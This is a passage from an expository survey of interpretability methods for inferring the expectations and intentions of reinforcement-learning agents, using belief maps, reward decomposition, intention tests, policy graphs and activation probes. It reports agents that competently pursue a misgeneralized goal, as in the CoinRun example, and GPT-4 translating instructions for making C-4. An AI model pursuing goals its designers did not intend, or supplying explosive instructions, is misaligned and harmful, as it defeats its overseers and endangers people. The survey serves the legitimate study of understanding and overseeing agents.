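Anderson and colleagues also scored descriptions that participants wrote at the end of their sessions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group. The difference between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who had not was also significant (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

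The saliency maps and reward bars again drew attention to different things. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of them had seen saliency maps, but this could easily be chance, since about half of all participants had seen them. Only eight participants noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even when it was attacking an enemy, but all eight had seen the reward bars, which is a more striking result.

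These expectations were wrong for the trained agent, which seemed never to attack a friendly fort unless it had no other option. They came from its training, when it sometimes attacked at random to explore, and its value estimates still included the losses from such accidents. No map of the current frame would show this, because the agent's mistake was to predict events that did not happen.

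## Can the outcome an agent expects be recovered?

Reward bars show something about what an agent expects, because they split its value estimates into parts. Yau and colleagues objected that attribution shows what prompts an action but not what the agent expects from it, and they wanted to recover the expected states themselves. They argue that these states cannot be recovered from Q-values alone and must be recorded while the agent is learning.

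### Two futures with the same value

Their example is a chain of two decisions, without discounting. At the start, $s_0$, action $a_0$ leads to state $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$, and neither earns anything. At $s_1$, the agent earns 2 for $a_0$ and 1 for $a_1$. At $s_2$, it earns 1 for $a_0$ and 2 for $a_1$. An agent that chooses well earns 2 by either route, so

$$Q(s_0,a_0) = Q(s_0,a_1) = 2$$

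Someone who knows only these values can't tell whether the agent expects to pass through $s_1$ or $s_2$. The delivery robot has the same kind of tie after its left turn, where the ramp and the lift are both worth 9.

Yau and colleagues state this as a theorem. They write that "it is not possible to produce a post-hoc interpretation" in any Markov decision process with several optimal policies. They conclude that this rules out training a model to predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

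The proof doesn't support such general wording. A referee of the paper by Yau and colleagues pointed out that one counterexample shows only that an interpretation is not always possible. If the building had no lift and the robot had two identical controls for turning left, there would be several optimal policies, but they would all lead through the same places. The ambiguity can also arise without a tie. The robot's 8.1 could come from a reward of 10 on the third move or a reward of 9 on the second, since 0.9 × 9 is also 8.1.

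The theorem also concerns only what one can infer from values. In the chain, anyone with the full table of Q-values who knows where each action leads can work out what follows $a_0$. The agent reaches $s_1$, where the values are 2 and 1, so it chooses $a_0$ again. With a simulator, one can run the policy instead. A network's hidden activations may also contain information about the future that its final scores leave out, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding a plan there.

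Running the policy shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent expects. A Q-learning agent calculates only values, so it is not obvious that it expects any particular states. Yau and colleagues attribute to it an implicit estimate of future states. In practice, they recover the experiences that produced the Q-values, weighted by how much each contributed. If those experiences were unrepresentative, the agent's expectation in this sense is wrong, and running the policy may not reveal the error.

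### Belief maps

To preserve this information, Yau and colleagues keep a second table alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the belief map $H(s,a)$ lists how often the agent expects to take every possible action in every possible state from then on, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The update is the one used in Q-learning, except that a marker takes the place of the reward:

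$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The marker $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state.

Suppose the robot always takes the ramp, and its map for the ramp is already correct, with 1 for taking the ramp and 0.9 for going through the door of room 12. The map for turning left starts at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first update sets the value for the turn to 0.5, for the ramp to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for the door to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Later visits bring these values close to 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A robot that uses the lift ends up with the same values, but its 0.9 is for the lift instead of the ramp. An operator who knows that the lift is out of service could now tell the two robots apart.

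A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)_{s',a'}\, R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

The robot earns a reward only for going through the door. After the first update, the sum is 0.405 × 10 = 4.05, which equals the Q-value after the first visit. The sum then approaches 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

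Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the equation holds throughout learning if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Both sides of the equation start at zero. Each update then combines the old map, the marker and the next state's map in the same proportions in which Q-learning combines the old value, the reward and the next state's value. If the equation held before the update, multiplying each of the three map terms by the rewards and summing gives the matching Q-learning term, so the equation also holds afterwards.

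The equation alone doesn't show that a map is right, because the ramp map and the lift map both give 8.1. We can trust the map because it has gone through the same updates as the Q-values. Nobody can reconstruct those updates from the finished Q-values.

In deep Q-learning, a second network learns the belief map. Networks start from random weights, so the two sides of the equation don't match initially and the induction has no base case. Yau and colleagues mention this problem and rely on a well-configured network to converge anyway. The induction step fails too, because adjusting a network's weights for one state changes its outputs for others, and the two networks don't necessarily change in matching ways.

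Belief maps also take up a lot of memory. A building with 50 positions and four actions requires 200 Q-values, one for each pair of position and action. Each pair also needs its own map with 200 entries, so the maps contain 40,000 numbers in total. For continuous states, Yau and colleagues suggest grouping similar states or using a network that estimates densities.

### The blackjack player that sticks early

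Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three standard problems. One was a simplified blackjack, in which the player either draws another card or stops, and loses by going over 21. They trained an agent on 500,000 games. When it held 10 against a dealer's 7, the map for drawing a card showed that the agent expected to keep drawing until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because all face cards count as 10.

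Yau and colleagues also trained an agent on a small, fixed store of past experience, and compared both agents' maps with forward simulations for a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. The weaker agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after a hit, and they argue that this explains why it sticks early. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the expected bust must come from later draws. A saliency map of the current cards would not show this. A simulation would show how often the agent actually goes bust, but not that its values rest on an exaggerated risk.

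The other two experiments are less informative. In cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the deep network's maps were fuzzier than those from a Q-table. In the taxi problem, the agent collects a passenger from one of four places on a grid and drives them to another. Maps drawn at successive points of a trip show which squares the agent expects to visit, with and without the passenger. The referee who had questioned the theorem asked whether the cartpole maps showed anything more than that the agent was doing something reasonable. The same referee could not see the bias that the paper reported for the taxi network.

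Yau and colleagues checked numerically that the consistency equation held, but this can't confirm the predicted states, for the reason given above. Another referee asked how anyone could falsify the interpretations, and suggested building an agent whose intent is known in advance. The blackjack comparison is the best evidence that belief maps show something a simulation would miss. However, the researchers created that mismatch by restricting the training data, and the paper's meta-reviewer asked for evidence that such mismatches occur in realistic settings.

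### Running the policy forward

Forward simulation works on an agent that has already been trained. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a program finds the action the policy would choose in the current state, uses a model of the environment to predict the next state, and repeats this for a set number of steps. Classifiers then translate the states into terms that users understand, such as "next to a trap".

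Users can also ask why the agent did not do something else. In the example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, some traps and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method constructs an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the learned values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ is the learned Q-value, and $Q_I$ favours the actions the user named. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The program simulates both policies and lists the consequences that differ.

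In a pilot survey, 82 people compared sample explanations and preferred those that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The survey did not measure how much they understood. In a user study reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that complete explanations of a policy were generally more effective than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter, and no less effective when they were longer.

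Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that van der Waa and colleagues' 2018 method follows only the most probable trajectory and requires a fully known environment model. The first objection can matter a great deal, because if each of five moves has its most likely result 80 per cent of the time, all five do so in only about a third of runs. But van der Waa and colleagues also allow for a learned model, and for a chain of probabilities instead of a single trajectory.

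Even a perfect simulation of what will happen could not replace a belief map, which shows what the robot expects to happen. If the lift broke down last week, a simulator that includes the fault would show the robot waiting at the lift doors, while the robot's belief map from training would show it riding to room 12. The operators need the simulation to find out what will go wrong, and the belief map would help them understand why the robot chose that route.

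### Agents that plan

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues pointed to rollouts from agents that use a model of their environment to simulate several courses of action before choosing one. These rollouts are part of the calculation that produces the action, unlike a belief map or a simulation run afterwards.

Ruggeri and colleagues consider these rollouts unreliable explanations because small errors in the model accumulate over many steps, and a few sampled futures cover only a fraction of what could happen. These are good reasons not to use rollouts to predict what the agent will do. They matter less for recovering what the agent expected, because if the agent acted on a mistaken rollout, that rollout still shows what it expected. However, some agents use their model only to generate extra training data, and their policy then acts without using a rollout. For these agents, a rollout produced afterwards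 is just another forward simulation that played no part in the choice of action.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

A further group of methods breaks the Q-value into parts. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states the agent expects and 10 that explain it by the expected reward, and reward decomposition is prominent in the second group. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give each type of reward its own estimate, so that

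$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

where $c$ runs over the types. To explain why an agent prefers one action, they subtract the other action's estimates type by type. Suppose the robot's designers had rewarded or penalised five things. Turning left beats turning right by 1.5 on speed, 1.0 on battery use and 0.2 on noise, but loses by 1.6 on crowding and 0.4 on wheel wear.

If the list is long, Juozapaitis and colleagues select the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 2.0, so speed and battery use are enough, because together they add up to 2.5. They then select the disadvantages that make each of these advantages necessary. Without battery use, the advantage would be only 1.5, and crowding alone would outweigh it.

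The estimates make sense together only if they all assume the same future behaviour. In an earlier algorithm called HRA, each estimate covers one type of reward and assumes that the agent will then do whatever is best for that type. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA on a small grid with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. In the cell directly below the treasure, where one step up would have ended the episode with a reward of 15, the agent kept walking into a wall. It expected about the same treasure from every action, plus some gold from any action that did not end the episode, so by its own estimates it was always better to collect the treasure later.

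A variant of the SARSA algorithm avoids this inconsistency by learning from the actions the agent takes in training. But its estimates include the results of random exploration, as did those of the agent that expected losses at friendly forts. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every estimate using the action with the highest total value. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy when they are stored in a table.

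They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. This task includes shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. The decomposition showed that shaping rewards dominated nearly all decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. In the HRA agent, some estimates for penalties were large and positive, which must be wrong because a sum of penalties cannot be positive. The researchers traced these estimates to small early errors from the optimiser, which later updates had amplified.

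### Splitting the value by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by when the agent expects each reward. In its example, a drone can take a path with four coins worth 1 each or a path with a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. Split by time, they are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26), which shows that the coins are worth more only because they come sooner.

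To learn such a list, the network outputs one number for each future step and a last number for all rewards after those steps. Training moves the first number towards the reward just received. It moves each later number towards the discounted number one place earlier in the next state's list, since a reward three steps away will be two steps away after the next move. Training only the total did not divide it correctly among the steps.

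Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents, using each old agent as the teacher for a new one. The new agents scored slightly higher in all three games, for example 399 against 386.9 in *Breakout*, and training was about 10 per cent slower. The predictions therefore come from a new agent that may not play exactly like the old one.

In *Space Invaders*, the retrained agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps and was less certain about the timing further ahead. In *Seaquest*, firing immediately rather than waiting brought a reward sooner but made no lasting difference. Towers and colleagues also made separate saliency maps for near and distant rewards in *Breakout*. The map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. A map of the whole Q-value mixes the two, which could be one reason bricks are bright in some of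 the maps described earlier.

Forty steps is a short horizon for these agents. With their discount factor of 0.99, if rewards came at a steady rate in an endless game, about two thirds of the Q-value would come from rewards after the fortieth step, which remain combined in a single number.

Splitting by type or time would not distinguish the ramp from the lift, because both routes bring the same reward on the same move. Ruggeri and colleagues address this by letting the user choose the outcome to predict. They estimate

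$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big]$$

where $o$ is the chosen outcome and $h$ is the number of steps ahead. If $o$ is 1 when the robot takes the lift and 0 otherwise, the result is the probability that it takes the lift at step $h$. One step after the left turn, this is 1 for the lift robot and 0 for the ramp robot.

The method treats the policy as a black box and learns from recorded moves, including ones the policy would not have chosen. It estimates what follows those moves in the environment where they were made. Trained on fresh blackjack games, it would give the true risk of going bust, not the exaggerated risk in the weak agent's values.

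Ruggeri and colleagues also describe a 2021 design by Lin and colleagues that makes such predictions part of the agent. One network predicts outcomes defined by the user, and a second calculates the Q-value from those predictions. The agent's choice therefore depends on the predicted outcomes by design, but these include only the outcomes the user defined.

### What each method needs

| Method | Needed during training | Needed afterwards | Distinguishes ramp from lift? |
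|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | A second table or network, updated with the Q-values | Nothing further | Yes |
| Forward simulation | Nothing | A simulator or learned model | Yes |
| Rollouts of a planning agent | An agent that learns or receives a model and plans with it | A record of its rollouts | Yes, if its model includes both |
| Split by type of reward | Separate rewards and estimates for each type | Nothing further | No |
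| Split by time of reward | A longer output and a different training loss | Retraining, if the agent already exists | No |
| User-defined future outcomes | Nothing | Recorded moves and access to the policy | Yes, if the user asks about the lift |

Operators who buy a finished robot can use forward simulation or user-defined outcomes to find out which route it will take, without the supplier's help in training. If the robot was trained on unrepresentative trips, neither method would recover the expectations behind its values. Recovering those would require the supplier to have kept a belief map or a suitable split of the values from the start. Operators who can't query the policy can still watch the robot. *Intention-aware policy graphs* builds its explanations from partial observations of an agent's behavior.

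## Can intention be judged from behaviour alone?

Operators can watch the robot make its deliveries even if the supplier tells them nothing about its neural network. Several methods are designed to infer an agent's intent from such observations. Most of them also need something else, such as a chance to change the environment or a list of the agent's possible goals.

### Would the agent act differently if the outcome were guaranteed?

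At the junction, the test from *The Reasons that Agents Act* showed that the robot did not turn left in order to switch on the corridor lights. The test has two formal versions. The subjective version relies on the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative policy and $U$ the agent's utility, which measures how good a result is for it. In simplified form, the agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if some alternative satisfies

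$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ were guaranteed to be the same as under its own policy. The full definition also allows the guarantee to hold only in some circumstances.

The set $Y$ must not contain anything unnecessary. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits would be enough on its own. If she were guaranteed all three whether or not she donated, she might as well keep her money, so she intends all three. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but leaving that out of the guarantee makes no difference, so she does not intend it.

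Since nobody can simply read off a network's beliefs, the behavioural version replaces the inequality with something an observer can check:

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_\pi})$$

Here $M$ is the real environment, $M_{Y_\pi}$ is the same environment with the outcomes guaranteed, and $\Gamma$ gives the policy the agent follows in each. An outcome counts as intended if guaranteeing it changes what the agent does.

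The paper proves that the two versions agree if the agent always does the best it can, however the environment changes, and if it prefers its policy to the alternative only when it gains something by doing so. The second condition is needed because of ties. By the subjective version, the robot intends the delivery because guaranteeing it would make the two turns equally good. But a robot that happens to break ties in favour of the left would still turn left, so the behavioural version would miss the intention.

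The researchers tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help.

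In another case, the two versions can give different answers. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to. The researchers then guaranteed one outcome of the translation by adding that the user already knew how to make C-4. This changed GPT-4's behaviour to a refusal, so by the behavioural version it had intended to cause the user to know how to make C-4.

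The researchers offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the message mentioned C-4. It would then have had no belief connecting the translation with C-4, and by the subjective version it did not intend to teach anyone to make the explosive. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the explicit mention of C-4 changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional.

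On both readings, GPT-4 reacted to the mention of C-4 rather than to the guarantee. A control could test this by naming the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refuses that request too, we can't infer from the original refusal how it responds to a guaranteed outcome. The added sentence would then be a fat-hand intervention, like moving the robot to another floor to test whether it follows the poster. The control would not show whether GPT-4 had recognised the instructions the first time, which matters for the subjective version.

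### How close is the policy to the best way of causing the outcome?

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether an agent was acting towards the harm that occurred. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent's policy with the policies most and least likely to cause the event. Their intention quotient for a state $s$ is

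$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

where $P_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the event follows from $s$ under the agent's policy, and $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under comparison could achieve. The quotient is 1 for an agent that does everything it can to cause the event and 0 for one that does everything it can to avoid it. The denominator is the scope of agency, $\sigma(s)$. If it is small, the agent could hardly have influenced the event, and the quotient is weak evidence. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients and weight each one by its scope.

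Suppose the robot has hit a cleaner's trolley. A few seconds before the impact, the probability of hitting it was 0.9 under the policy most likely to do so, 0.1 under the most careful policy, and 0.7 under the robot's own policy. The quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, with a scope of 0.8. Just before the impact, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.8 in the same order, so the quotient is 0.25 and the scope only 0.2. The weighted quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.65. An ordinary average would be 0.5, but the weighting gives more influence to the earlier moment, when the robot could still have avoided the trolley.

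In a case study by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a simulated car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the car's view. The researchers treat a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the average scope is at least 0.5. For the collision itself, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then generated similar scenarios by varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, just enough for them to conclude that there was evidence the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

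They also compared this car with two others. The first car's figures differ slightly from those above, presumably because the scenarios are random samples.

| Car | Scenarios | Quotient | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

In the original collision, the three policies seemed impossible to tell apart with any confidence. Their differences appeared only in situations where the cars had more control.

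In addition to observation, the method requires an accurate model of the environment and a policy that a program can analyse exactly. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that a neural network would first have to be translated into that form.

A high quotient also doesn't mean the agent wanted the event. If turning left always switches on the corridor lights and turning right never does, the robot's left turn has a quotient and scope of 1 for the lights, although the guarantee test shows it doesn't intend them. Similarly, a car that drives fast to arrive on time and ignores pedestrians could have close to the highest possible probability of hitting one. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because they don't know what the agent believes. Their figures are stronger evidence that a collision wasn't bad luck than that the car intended it.

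### A graph of what the agent usually does

The method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* needs only recordings of the agent. An analyst chooses statements that are true or false in any situation, such as "the robot is carrying a parcel". Recorded situations in which the same statements are true count as one state. A program counts how often each action and next state follow each state, which gives estimates of $P(s', a \mid s)$. The result is a graph whose nodes are readable states and whose arrows show what tends to happen next.

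The analyst also supplies the desires that the agent might have. Each desire $d$ consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would fulfil it there, such as handing over the parcel at the door of room 12. The intention value of a state is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p)$$

The sum covers every path $p$ from $s$ to a state in $S_d$. Suppose that, in the recordings, the robot turns left on 80 per cent of its visits to the junction, reaches the door on 90 per cent of those trips, and then hands over the parcel 95 per cent of the time. If no other route leads to the door, the intention value at the junction is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The analyst attributes an intention only if the value reaches a chosen commitment threshold, so the robot at the junction would be said to intend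 to deliver the parcel at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour, but the agent fulfils a smaller share of the intentions attributed to it. The researchers measured this trade-off in *Overcooked*, a game in which two agents cook onion soup and serve it. Coverage, which they call interpretability, is the share of time the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability is the probability that it fulfils an attributed intention. They guessed that the agents desired to start filling an empty pot, to add onions to a partly filled one, and to serve soup.

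Reliability, the probability that an agent fulfils an intention attributed to it, is informative only together with coverage, the share of the time that the agent has such an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had a coverage of 77 per cent and a reliability of 91 per cent. In a different kitchen, coverage was only about 15 per cent for the agents that specialised in serving, because they seemed to be idle most of the time. An agent that acted at random in that kitchen also had high reliability, but only in states that occurred less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

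Even high coverage and reliability don't show that a graph has captured the policy. The researchers also used the graphs to play the game, choosing actions with the recorded probabilities. In one kitchen, the original agent and its partner scored about 108 points. The score fell to zero when a graph that omitted the partner's position replaced the agent, while a graph that included it did at least as well as the original. Coverage and reliability hardly differed between the graphs, so neither measure showed that some graphs lacked essential information.

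The graph can attribute only desires the analyst has listed. Long stretches without any attributed intention can suggest what is missing from the list. In one game, such a stretch lasted about 80 steps, and a closer look showed that the agent was stuck because its partner had not passed it a plate. But a wrongly listed desire can also fit the behaviour well. The intention value only predicts what the agent will bring about, so if the analyst listed switching on the corridor lights as a desire, the graph would attribute that intention to the robot too.

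### Replacing the network with a program

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also suggested turning a trained network into a program that people can read. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) did this in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* for a network that drives a simulated racing car. They first wrote a sketch, a template that limits the program's form. Their sketch allowed if-then rules that switch between PID controllers, which push a sensor reading towards a target based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the reading is changing.

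A search then looks for the program $e$ whose actions are closest to those of the network $e_N$:

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

Here $H$ is a set of sensor histories. At first they all come from the network's own driving, but a half-finished program may steer towards a wall, which the network never did. The search therefore repeatedly lets the program drive, computes what the network would have done in the same situations, and adds these cases to $H$. Without this step, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could complete a lap.

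One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 in the simulator's units. Otherwise, it aims for 0.40. This rule is easy to follow, but it is less clear how well it describes the network, because Verma and colleagues compare how the program and the network drive but not how often they choose the same action.

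| Measure | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time on CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 s | 61.56 s |
| Lap time on Aalborg | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |
| Standard deviation of steering on CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation of steering on Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program was slower than the network, steered much more smoothly and coped better with new tracks. This is a good reason to let the program drive, but it counts against using the program to explain the network. Someone who used the program to predict the network's behaviour would have expected the network to finish on four tracks where it crashed.

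The mismatch is partly deliberate. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the method as a use of imitation learning, but Verma and colleagues point out that they use the network only to guide the search for a high-reward program, not to match it perfectly. The sketch also permitted only controllers with targets, so the presence of target engine speeds in the program doesn't show that the network has goals. The method worked only with sensor readings, so the delivery robot's camera images would first have to be turned into a few meaningful numbers.

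### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite work by Ng and Russell from 2000, also starts from behaviour. It assumes that an agent is maximizing some unknown reward function and looks for the one that best explains the agent's recorded behaviour.

More than one reward function usually fits an agent's behaviour. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is optimal, so that reward function fits any behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data on what the agent does. This ambiguity differs from the one in the theorem of Yau and colleagues, which concerned futures with the same Q-values.

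Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a distinction made by Amin and Singh in 2016. Some pairs of reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, as when one doubles every reward in the other. Other pairs fit the observed behaviour equally well but would lead to different behaviour in situations the agent has not met. For the delivery robot, a reward for delivering the parcel and a reward for reaching the charging dock are a pair of the second kind, and we couldn't tell them apart from another thousand recorded trips to the same room.

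### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *CoinRun*, where collecting the coin is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. Earlier attribution work on *CoinRun* had found features that respond to coins, but such features don't show that a policy is trying to reach the coins.

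The agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made it possible for the agent to pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall.

| Situation | If it seeks the coin | If it seeks the wall | If it moves right | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin next to the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
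| Coin elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Generally ran to the end |
| Wall lets it through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Passes through | Passed through |

The critic's value estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. Anyone who inferred the goal from the value function would therefore have concluded that the agent was seeking the wall, but the actor, which chooses the actions, kept moving right.

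Counting collected coins would also have been misleading, since the agent often happens to collect the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with a random coin position, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

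The guarantee test leads to the same conclusion. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the agent keeps running to the end even with a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its policy. Checking every combination of outcomes would be infeasible, so someone has to suspect that the coin matters before they can test it.

An agent may also do badly in a new situation because it has no useful behaviour there. To distinguish this from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with the probability of the same path under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, one agent went to the place where the goal had been during training, and the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route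 and got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation needs a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes infeasible as environments get larger.

More varied training can prevent the wrong goal from forming. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. But when the agent had to find cheese in a maze, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. The amount of variety needed is therefore hard to predict.

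Sometimes the training doesn't determine which goal would be wrong. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" would have earned full reward in training, so nobody could have known which one the agent had learned without a test that separated colour from shape.

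If the operators moved the delivery robot's charging dock away from room 12, the parcel would still be addressed to that room. If the robot still goes there, it may be delivering the parcel, or it may go there whatever the label says. To find out which, the operators would have to give it a parcel for room 14.

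## Can a plan or a goal be found inside the network?

We could use a parcel for room 14 to test where the robot is heading, but only from its behaviour. Researchers have also looked for plans and goals inside networks, a topic Montavon and colleagues left out of their tutorial. Looking inside might distinguish a robot that will take the ramp from one that will take the lift, even though both have the same Q-value for turning left.

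### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. For each class $k$ it computes a score

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights learned for that class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Suppose the robot sometimes takes the ramp and sometimes the lift. The operators could record its activations at the junction on many trips, label each recording by the route that followed, and train a probe to predict the label.

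An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the route, but the network may not use that information. For example, the robot might take the lift whenever its battery is low, but decide this only at the lift doors. A probe could then predict the route at the junction from the battery level, before any plan exists. A probe can also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

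One way to look for a plan or a goal inside a network is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one activation from the second run into the first, and let the calculation continue. For example, in a small network that returns the larger of two numbers, the input (3, 2) gives hidden activations of 1, 0 and 5 and an output of 3. The input (0, 2) gives activations of 0, 2 and 2 and an output of 2. Copying the third neuron's activation into the first run lowers the output from 3 to 1.5, while copying the first neuron's activation lowers it only to 2.5. Copying the second neuron's activation raises the output to 4, which is higher than in either run. No input activates the first two neurons together, so patching can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself.

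### From a hypothesis to a changed move

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes and edits to look for plans in an agent that plays *Sokoban*. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model of the game for simulating moves. Its network, called a DRC, has three layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

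Earlier work had found that such agents solve more levels when given extra time to compute. This suggests planning, though a complicated set of learned reactions might have the same effect. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

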